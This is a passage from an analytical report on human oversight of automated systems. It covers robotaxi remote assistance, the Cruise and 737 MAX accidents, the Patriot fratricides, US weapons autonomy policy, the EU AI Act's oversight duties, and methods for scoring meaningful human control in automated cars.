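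The example with 829 cars does not reconstruct that day, because the cars were not all there at once and the figure of 70 assistants dates from two months later. By Waymo's own numbers, the average workload was probably modest. Even if each of 7,000 crossings had needed one minute of an assistant's time, the total would be about 117 hours, which 11 people could have covered between noon and 11 p.m. So a shortage of staff over the day probably did not cause the backlog. More likely, thousands of requests came within an hour or two, stuck cars sent repeated requests, or few of the people on duty could answer. If half of the 7,000 requests had come in a single hour, they would have occupied 58 assistants.

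In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings argued that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote operations. A fixed ratio of cars to assistants would be a poor rule, though the simplest, because one assistant for every 43 cars is more than enough on an ordinary day but far too few in a blackout. A fixed ratio would also penalise a company whose cars rarely request help.

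A better rule would set the longest acceptable wait and require the company to show in a drill that it can meet that limit when traffic signals fail across its largest city. A limit of thirty seconds would match what California already requires for calls from emergency officials. The company would also need a plan for when the queue grows anyway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more people or move work to another centre. Taking cars off the road is the quickest option in a crisis, as long as the company starts early, because a car that has to cross eight junctions without working signals to reach its depot may need help at each one.

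More assistants would not have cleared every jam. A commentator at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Someone has to free those cars in the right order, and an assistant who sees one car for forty seconds cannot know the order. The job requires a monitor who has a map of the whole fleet and the authority to direct the assistants.

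The most effective remedy was probably to reduce how often the cars request help. Waymo has since updated them to deal better with dark traffic signals, so the company will need fewer assistants in the next power cut. The update does not lower the number needed in a flood or an earthquake, when the cars will request help with different problems.

### The Cruise crash

More staff would also have made little difference in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres).

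California State Assembly staff describe the crash without mentioning Cruise's remote employees, but the distance gives an idea of how long those employees had to intervene. Assuming the car averaged 5 km/h, it covered the six metres in just over four seconds. In that time an assistant would have had to receive the alert, open the video, realise that a person was under the car and send a command to stop. Distracted drivers in the German insurers' simulator could take almost as long just to look at the road. The cameras may not have shown the woman once she was underneath.

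A remote operator with full authority to stop the car would therefore almost certainly have been too late, unless the car had waited for her before moving. Cruise recalled its software the following month because, after some collisions, a car could try to pull over when it should have stayed put. The engineers who chose that response had more control over the outcome than any remote operator.

The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the company.

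California's 2026 rules give remote assistants the power to stop a car and keep it stopped. This power was worth adding, but it is useful only if the car gives them time to use it. Waymo told Markey that its collision alerts should reach staff in about a tenth of a second, and that a car that detects a collision is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Pulling over is usually right after a scraped bumper, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car and the car cannot detect them.

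After any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, a car should stay where it is until a remote assistant has seen that the person is clear of it. If the cameras cannot show this, the car should wait for somebody at the scene to check, except where staying put is plainly worse, as on a railway crossing. The company should reserve a few qualified people for these calls so that they do not wait behind several hundred routine requests, such as questions about traffic lights.

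## Setting the requirement for pilots, weapon operators and overseers of AI systems

California certifies remote assistants for each type of request. Similarly, pilots have long had to qualify separately for each type of large aircraft. Armed forces and the European Union have also set requirements for people who supervise automation. The table compares three sets of rules. Its weapons column follows the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and its last column the EU's AI Act of 2024.

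| Question | Airline pilots in the EU | Operators of US autonomous weapons | Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must qualify? | Every pilot at the controls | Everyone who operates the weapon | Whoever the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it |
| In what? | One type of aircraft, including emergencies | The weapon's capabilities, the procedures for using it and the law of war | The "necessary competence", which the Act does not define |
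| Who checks? | An examiner approved by the aviation authority | The military service that fields the weapon | The organisation itself |
| How often? | Every six months by the airline, every year for the rating | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| What happens on failure? | The pilot may not fly that type until she passes | The directive sets no consequence for the operator | No rule for the overseer; the organisation risks a fine |

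Only the airline rules let an outsider check whether a particular person is currently qualified. The rules for weapon operators and overseers of AI systems leave the standard largely to the organisation that wants to use the system.

### Type ratings and drone certificates

Besides a general flying licence, an airline pilot needs a type rating, which covers one type of aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, and sometimes closely related types. Pilots learn the aircraft's systems in class and its handling in a simulator, then take a test with an examiner. The rating is valid for a year. To carry passengers, pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

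Simulators make these rules workable. In one session, an examiner can simulate an engine failure during take-off and then the closure of the destination airport. Most airline pilots will never lose an engine during a real take-off, but they rehearse it regularly. Bainbridge thought reliable automation would require this spending on practice.

Such a system does not suit pilots of small drones, because there are too many of them and most do too little harm to warrant it. The EU therefore bases its requirements for them on the risk of the flight.

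| Flight | What the remote pilot must do |
|---|---|
| A drone under 250 grams, built to the EU's lightest class | Read the manual |
| A somewhat heavier drone, or a large one kept far from people | Take an online course and pass 40 multiple-choice questions with at least 75% |
| A drone of up to 4 kg flown near people | Also practise alone, declare having done so, and pass 30 more questions |
| A riskier flight, such as one beyond the pilot's sight | Complete the training that the aviation authority requires for that operation |
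| A flight with risks like those of crewed aviation, such as carrying passengers | Hold a pilot's licence |

The certificates from the online and supplementary exams last five years. The third row is the weak point because pilots vouch for their own practice. In Kharkwal's mock driving test, the driver rated himself more highly than the examiner did, which gives some reason to distrust such declarations. Still, the lower rows show that a regulator can test a very large number of amateurs on the rules and limits at little cost.

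### The Boeing 737 MAX

The type rating seems to be the most demanding requirement any controller faces, but it failed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward on the wing. The engines tended to push the nose higher when it was already high, so Boeing added an automatic trim function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like its predecessor.

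MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. When a sensor measured a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilot countered the movement with the trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

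Regulators let pilots of the previous 737 fly the MAX on the same type rating after a short computer course. Boeing had a commercial reason to want this, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). In 2016 Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA staff who decided on training did not know that Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful as in its original design.

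Boeing argued that MCAS would rarely operate, and that pilots already knew what to do if it malfunctioned. They would treat the problem as a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail moves without a command. The procedure is to hold the nose up, correct the trim and flip two switches that cut power to the tail's motor. Boeing relied on guidance that pilots would react within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

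The simulator tests behind Boeing's safety assessment were also too easy. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing simulated the tail moving by itself but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A failed sensor sets off several other warnings at once, and the pilots have to work out which one matters.

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column started shaking, which normally warns of a stall, and the displays warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew raised the flaps, the automated system MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain corrected it more than twenty times while the first officer searched for a checklist. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.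 The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The evening before Flight 610, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after flipping the cut-out switches. That crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help them think, and they still needed minutes rather than four seconds. Better pilots might have saved Flight 610, as some commentators concluded, but an airliner's safety case has to cover weaker licensed crews too.

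Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of the runaway procedure. Boeing's first bulletin still did not name MCAS, but a message to airlines a few days later did. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The crew flipped the switches, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail without power. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

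The Ethiopian crew had left the engines at take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn. The NTSB rightly objected that Ethiopia's investigators paid too little attention to the crew's performance in their final report. But that performance doesn't justify Boeing's assumption, because the pilots had to control their speed, sort through false warnings and carry out the procedure at the same time, and nobody had required them to practise doing all three together.

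The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Every MAX pilot must complete simulator training that covers MCAS. Before the aircraft returned to service, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the EU tested the new training on airline crews with different levels of experience.

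An examiner can test pilots only on what the manufacturer has disclosed about the aircraft. Boeing left MCAS out of the manual, so it was also missing from the course, the simulator and the test, and the Lion Air pilots could pass every check without knowing about it. Disclosure alone was not enough for the Ethiopian Airlines crew, who flew after the warnings had gone out. A less powerful MCAS would have helped them more than additional information in the manual.

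### US Directive 3000.09

The US directive on weapons covers design and training together. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. There was no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the one to use, subject to a check for a replacement.

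The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Firlej and Taeihagh explain that American officials chose "judgment" over "control" in the 2012 version because "control" could imply constant human input, which they considered too restrictive. A US delegation told a group of government experts that an operator who approves strikes by reflex may control every aspect of a weapon while exercising hardly any judgment. On this view, a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the area, time and kind of target. The weapon must then stay within those limits, or else stop or ask for further input.

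The directive requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities and in how to use it lawfully. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The interface must show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear steps for turning functions on and off.

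Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the interface and the training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Requiring a demonstration is better than reviewing a course outline because it calls for evidence about the equipment and the people together. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or its intended targets requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

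The directive does not set a minimum decision time, a pass mark or a retest interval. A four-second decision and a four-hour one could both count as appropriate. Some flexibility is reasonable because the policy covers everything from missile defences to drones, but it means that each weapon needs its own figures, which the public will rarely see.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised autonomous systems that defend bases or ships against fast or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects such as incoming missiles and not at people. The general rules on design, testing and training still apply to both. CSIS argues for a wider definition that would explicitly include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons. This fits the directive's wording, which classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by what they are made of.

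Armies are also attracted to software that leaves the operator less to do because drones need so many people. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon predicts a move from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that prediction is right, operators will do more of the kind of monitoring that test drivers do badly.

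The department may also lack the staff to check its own standards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps to manage education on the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the vacancies concern the whole department. The presidential memorandum also ordered a training curriculum on AI and its limitations for national security staff within 120 days, which will require people to teach it.

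### The Patriot incidents of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, trained operators of Patriot, an automated American ground-based missile defence system, had about a minute to question the system, far longer than a driver gets. Patriot's radar and computer classify approaching objects, and in this case the crew decided whether to fire.

A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Sources date the event to 22 or 23 March because the official summary puts it at 23:48, which was 02:48 the next day in Kuwait (The Register, 2004). The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them.

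Several safeguards had already failed. The Tornado carried equipment meant to identify it as friendly by answering a radio query, but the equipment did not answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had appeared to the crew to be working normally. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, they covered missiles from around the world, and the computer classified the aircraft by measurements such as speed, altitude and angle of descent. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

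The battery was operating in autonomous mode, which did not mean that the missile launched itself. Part of its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the full picture of nearby air traffic that headquarters could have provided.

The Cove puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes and says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore probably their best check. But the Ministry of Defence notes that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. An operator who waited would have gone against her training and, as far as she knew, risked the lives of everyone in the battery.

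The inquiry described the crew as fully trained, while New Lines Magazine writes that they apparently lacked sufficient training. These accounts can both be true, because the crew's course had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise a false alarm, which they needed to do that night. The MAX pilots were in a similar position.

The crew therefore had enough time in a minute to press a button, but probably not to challenge the computer's classification. They had no independent information to check it against, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause (Hansard, 2004). The contributory factors he listed included the failed identification equipment, the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement. Better training would have helped most if the crew had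 also had a link to headquarters and permission to wait.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted the aircraft. The three incidents are hard to blame on one unusually careless crew, but they do not give an error rate, since nobody has published how many aircraft the batteries classified correctly.

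Under the 2023 directive, a similar battery would probably still not need the senior review, because it would count either as semi-autonomous or as a supervised defence against fast attacks, but the requirement for realistic training would apply. Crews that never see the computer make a mistake in training have little reason to expect one in combat, so to meet the requirement a service should put false alarms into every simulator course and count how often crews fire at friendly aircraft.

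### The EU AI Act

Patriot crews had a specific weapon to learn, whereas the EU's AI Act has to cover many kinds of system, including those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Its three main provisions on the people who use and oversee AI have different roles, as follows.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Under the 2024 text, companies that provide or use any AI system | Measures to give staff a sufficient level of AI literacy, suited to their background and the context |
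| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that people can oversee effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 14 is the most specific. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must be able to ignore or reverse a result and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

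Requirements for overseers should give authority more attention than they usually do. A recruiter may see that the software has wrongly rejected an applicant, but she cannot oversee the software if her manager expects her to clear 300 applications a day and justify every exception in writing. Article 26 entitles her to authority and support, and an inspector could check for both by looking at how often overseers reverse a result and what happens to them afterwards. Liu and Xu (2025) argue similarly in *Human-controllable AI* that a doctor who disputes a diagnosis must be able to change it and have the change take effect.

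Article 4 has applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Commission had also proposed replacing the companies' duty in Article 4 with a duty on governments and itself to encourage AI literacy. Employers should check the consolidated text for the negotiated wording.

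"Sufficient", "necessary" and "effectively" each need a definition, a measurement and a pass mark, as Souman and colleagues provided for design guidelines. Otherwise a deployer can formally meet the competence requirement with a certificate from an afternoon's course.

### Can overseers detect a wrong answer?

Article 14 assumes that competent people with good information will notice when AI is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician received descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

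The clinicians diagnosed some patients without help, which gave a baseline. For others, they saw advice from either a reasonably accurate model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased model might, for instance, be more likely to diagnose heart failure if a patient had a high body mass index. The researchers also randomly assigned clinicians to see the advice alone or with an explanation, which was an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray behind the model's answer.

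| Advice | Correct diagnoses without an explanation | Correct diagnoses with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Bad advice lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, nearly four times as much as good advice raised it. The explanations should have revealed the model's bias, but they recovered only about two points of the loss, which could easily be due to chance. Many of these clinicians accepted the model's wrong answers even though they were competent, had full authority to disagree and were not under the pressure of an incoming missile.

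The experiment used written cases in an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. The participants also had no training on the model or its weaknesses, whereas Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary training. On the other hand, overseers in real jobs become less vigilant after long runs of correct answers, and the survey was too short to show this effect. It also measured the clinicians' diagnoses, not whether they noticed that the model was biased. Still, the experiment is good evidence that qualified people do not reliably catch a biased system's errors, even when they are given an explanation of its output.

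A deployer could run a version of this experiment on its own staff by inserting known errors into the review queue and counting how many they catch. This would give a numerical measure of "necessary competence". If overseers catch only half of the errors, the deployer should report that figure whenever it describes their review as a safeguard, and the provider should reduce the system's error rate.

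### What cars can borrow

The requirements that transfer to mass-market cars are mostly those a company pays for once per model, because the cost per driver is then tiny. A carmaker could test its assumptions about reaction time on ordinary owners, with all the chimes and messages a real fault would trigger, as regulators eventually did with airline crews for the MAX. It could show before sale that its interface and instructions work together, as the US directive requires of some weapons. It could also tell drivers about every function that can steer or brake without their command.

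The type rating can be applied to drivers in a reduced form, as a short check for each automated function. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to count as a small change because training would have taken its customers' time and cost Boeing money. A carmaker has the same reason to present a software update as a small change, so the regulator should decide which updates require a new check.

The drone certificates are the closest model for testing private drivers. A free online exam for adaptive cruise control and a practical check for a Level 3 system would follow the same principle of requiring more of the operator where the risk is greater. An examiner should run the practical check.

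Regular simulator checks are much harder to copy. If two million drivers each needed a one-hour session twice a year, they would need about 714 simulators, each running 16 hours a day for 350 days a year (5,600 hours) with an examiner present. Thirty million drivers would need more than 10,000. Airlines can afford these checks because their pilots are few, are paid for the time, and carry a couple of hundred passengers each. Airline pilots also have a colleague in the next seat and an employer that can stop them from flying, safeguards that most motorists lack.

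The AI Act fills little of this gap. It leaves most requirements for AI in cars to separate vehicle legislation, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to a car's driving system. A private motorist is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. She also has no organisation that owes her training, authority and support.

Companies that run automated lorries or robotaxis, by contrast, employ their controllers and can put them in a simulator on a working day. Waymo already recertifies its remote assistants every six months, the same interval as airline pilots' checks. Regulators could reasonably require every such company to do the same, with an outside examiner and a few scenarios the company has not seen in advance.

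## Measuring whether the requirement is met and acting when it is not

A driving test assesses only one person, so a regulator approving a car model also needs to know whether the people who design, drive and supervise it have enough knowledge and control between them. In 2019 Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, and his colleagues proposed scoring this with an "evaluation cascade". It measures the tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility for it.

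### How the cascade works

As Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain, an assessor gives each person a score on a six-point scale, here taken as 0 to 5, for four aspects:

1. how far the person exercises operational control, such as steering and braking
2. how far the person is involved
3. how well the person understands the system and can use it
4. how well the person understands their moral responsibility for what it does

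The assessor keeps only the highest score on each aspect. She then works down the list, and wherever a score is higher than the one before it, she lowers it to match. The score she ends up with on the fourth aspect is the result. If M1 to M4 are the highest scores on the four aspects, this amounts to

result = min(M1, M2, M3, M4)

The weakest aspect therefore decides the result, and the order of the aspects affects only the scores along the way.

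The published example is a car that switches between manual and automated driving. It scored 5 for control, 4 for involvement, 2 for understanding the system and 2 for understanding responsibility, so the result was 2 out of 5. The assessors could easily establish whether someone or something was in control of the car, but they had much more trouble finding a person with an extensive understanding of what the system does in practice.

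The last 2 is harder to interpret because the cap would also have reduced a 5 to a 2. A carmaker that wants to improve its result needs the uncapped scores, because reminding people of their responsibility again will not help if they already understand it.

### Should divided knowledge count?

Suppose an assessor scores the driver of the car in the opening example and the engineer who set its braking limits. The scores are invented.

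| | Control | Involvement | Understands the system | Understands responsibility | Person's lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | **1** |
| Engineer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | **0** |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | |

The cascade's score of 4 out of 5 overstates how well the car is controlled, because it would be right only if one person in the car had both the driver's ability to brake and the engineer's knowledge of the system. The driver, who has to brake for the lorry, barely understands the system, and the engineer is at her desk.

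The 4 is defensible on a literal reading of the tracing condition, since the engineer alone scores 5 and 4 on the two kinds of understanding. The rule fails more clearly when each kind of understanding belongs to a different person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a gap was a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who overrate it. Suppose a programmer scores 0, 3, 5 and 1, and a commander scores 5, 5, 1 and 5. The highest score in each category is 5, so the case gets full marks under the cascade even though it counts as a failure under the theory.

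To make sure that one person has both kinds of understanding, the assessor should take the lower of each person's last two scores, then find the highest of these. The programmer and the commander then get 1 each, but the driver and the engineer would still get 4, so the motorway case needs a different correction.

One person's knowledge can help another only if it arrives in time. Two pilots can pool what they know because they sit side by side. An engineer's knowledge of stationary lorries can help the driver if it is built into a warning or an automatic brake, and an assessor can test for either. If that knowledge is only in a design document, the assessor should not count it towards what the driver can do in two seconds.

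The assessor could therefore run the cascade separately for each task and include only the people who can influence that task before its deadline. For braking on the motorway, that leaves only the driver, and the result is 1. The engineer has full control over deciding, before release, what the car should warn about, and might score 5, 5, 5 and 4 on that task, which gives 4. The carmaker can then see that its problem is the braking task.

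Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the highest score because control may already be guaranteed if one person performs an aspect perfectly. This makes sense for a car with a remote driver and a sleeping passenger, where the passenger's scores of zero should not lower the result. Scoring by task also handles this case, because the passenger has no task.

The cascade also has no separate score for attention. The test operator in the Tempe crash was well trained and knew the route, so an assessor could reasonably have given her a 4 or 5 for understanding and using the system. Her score for involvement would have reflected her watching television only if the assessor had based it on the video of her at work rather than on her job description.

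### How far to trust the scores

The scores are subjective, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the table as a compressed concept that its users, typically policymakers and engineers, can refine. Taking the highest and lowest scores has one technical advantage over averaging, because assessors only have to rank people, without claiming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. They still have to judge that a 2 for understanding is worse than a 4 for involvement, which is difficult because the two measure different things.

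A bigger problem is that adding a person to the list can raise the result but never lower it, so a company that wants a better result can name more engineers. Suppose five people all deserve a 2 for understanding, and the assessor has a one-in-four chance of overrating each of them. With only one person on the list, the score would be too high 25% of the time. With five, it would be too high 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), because overrating one person is enough to raise it.

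Scores also depend on what the assessor knows about the system. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (2020), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing conditions to three crashes: a Tesla that hit a lorry's trailer in Florida in 2016, the Tempe crash, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California in 2018. They concluded that none of the cars was under meaningful human control, partly because a vehicle should brake or swerve before hitting such an obstacle. They also doubted that the drivers could appreciate their own ability to react.

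Relying on an early report of the Tempe crash, they wrote that the software had classified the pedestrian as an anomaly and ignored her. The NTSB later found that the software had instead kept reclassifying her. The verdict on the car would be the same either way, but an assessor scoring the engineers' understanding needs to know which fault the engineers had missed.

Assessors could make the scores more reliable by tying each number to a test result. For example, a 4 for understanding might require 95% of a sample of ordinary owners to brake for a stationary lorry in a simulator without waiting for the car to brake. Calvert and Mecacci have written equations for an automated car that learns to overtake a cyclist, but they had to assume many of the relationships and left out some factors, such as the influence of society's values. For now, a pass rate on a specified task is more useful to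 a regulator than such equations.

### Shared steering and the sense of control

Another way to assess control is to record what drivers do and ask them how much control they felt they had. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports a driving simulator study that did both. The participants were 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft. Wearing virtual reality headsets, they steered along a two-way country road and repeatedly overtook slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. The car kept to 50 km/h, and they could not use the pedals.

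Each participant drove one trial by hand and then eight with automated steering, four in each of two modes:

- In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation can both apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver feels what the automation is trying to do and continually corrects it.
- In traded control, a push of more than 0.2 newton metres gives the driver full control. The automation gradually takes over again once she has stopped pushing for more than a second.

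In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them. Participants knew that the automation could make mistakes and that they had to intervene. After each trial they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, for example that they had sufficient control, that the car had understood their intentions and that they felt responsible. At the end they answered open questions.

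The data supported four of the study's eight predictions about how driving would differ between the modes. With shared steering, participants reacted sooner to the failure, used less peak force, intervened more often and kept a longer time to collision. The study found no evidence for the other four predictions, which included a smoother path and less conflict between the driver's force and the automation's.

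The differences in reaction time and number of interventions were large, at more than one standard deviation. But the researchers detected reactions and interventions differently in the two modes, which may account for part of these differences. They defined time to collision the same way in both modes, and it differed by only about a third of a standard deviation. This is modest evidence that shared steering helped people avoid the motorcyclist.

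The links between behaviour and ratings were weaker. The researchers confirmed one of the 15 links they had predicted. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood her. One false positive would be unsurprising in 15 tests at the 5% level, but this result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

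Participants also tended to feel more in control in trials where they reacted later to the failure, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. This result (p = 0.014) would not remain significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a carmaker that designed for the highest ratings of control could end up with drivers who react more slowly.

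Participants also rated shared steering higher for sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it, although the researchers had not predicted this and treat it as exploratory. Ratings for responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly. Participants accepted responsibility after being told they had it, even when the system could make that responsibility hard to fulfil.

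The car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to the driver, so the feeling of being understood came from how the steering was tuned. A carmaker could therefore improve the rating for that feeling by softening the steering, without making the car respond any better to its driver's reasons, which is what the tracking condition requires.

The open answers are more useful for design. Participants felt more in control when they could easily override the car and always had access to the wheel. They felt less in control when the wheel resisted them or when they had to readjust after an abrupt takeover. Some felt less responsible on straight, quiet roads. Classifying such answers also takes judgement. The two people who coded them initially agreed on only 38 of 57 factors and settled the rest by discussion.

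*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this experiment, concludes that behaviour can reveal parts of tracking but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. This seems right, because a driver who avoids a motorcyclist may understand the system's limits or may just have quick reflexes, and an examiner has to question the driver to find out which.

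The participants in the experiment were young and similar to one another, faced no danger, and did not have to control their speed, as real drivers do. They experienced eight failures in about 14 minutes, so they had little chance to become complacent. The study therefore cannot show whether shared steering would keep a commuter attentive after six months without a failure. The researchers present the results as preliminary evidence for their method and do not generalise them to other drivers or systems.

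### Choosing a remedy

When a test finds a deficit, the same researchers suggest that regulators could ask the manufacturer for a design change or require more training. They also warn that testing people on a badly designed system may only measure how well they cope with it. Training is worth trying first if ordinary people can learn what is missing. If trained drivers still fail, five remedies remain, the first of which usually preserves most of the system's usefulness.

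| Remedy | Deficit it can fix | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the interface | The driver misses a change of mode or has to fight the wheel | The car has not detected the problem, so it has nothing to display |
| Narrow the operating conditions | The driver could cope at a lower speed or on a simpler road | The car cannot recognise when it leaves those conditions |
| Add staff or time | One person has too much to watch, or the handover is too short | Private cars have no spare staff, and sensors have a limited range |
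| Let the vehicle reach a safe stop unaided | The driver does not respond | The car does not know that it should stop, or stopping there is dangerous |
| Withhold the system | Drivers still fail after the other remedies | |

In the opening example of the motorway car, a better display would remind the driver to watch the road, but it could not point out a lorry that the car has not recognised as a hazard. The display might help some drivers, and the carmaker should test it, but it does not address the main fault.

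Lowering the speed helps more. Suppose the lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to start braking because she first waits for the car to do it. If she then brakes at 6 m/s², she needs about 154 metres to stop from 110 km/h but only 97 metres from 80 km/h. With the same misunderstanding, she would hit the lorry at the higher speed but stop about three metres short of it at the lower one. That margin is too small for approval, and a car doing 80 on a fast motorway may create other hazards.

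A second person is not a realistic option in a private car. The carmaker could give the driver more time by adding a traffic service that reports breakdowns, but the service may not yet show a lorry that stopped 30 seconds ago. Level 3 cars have to provide that time by issuing take-over requests earlier.

An automatic stop is the best remedy when a driver has fainted or fallen asleep. It would not have saved the motorcyclist in the Delft simulator, because the automation there kept operating as normal. For an automatic stop to work in the case of the lorry, the engineers would have to make the car reliably detect stationary vehicles and brake for them. If they cannot, and drivers still fail the test at any practical speed, the company should leave the function out.

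The carmaker should set the pass mark before the first test and recruit new drivers to test each change. Drivers from the first test will be expecting a lorry, so they might do better even if the change didn't help.

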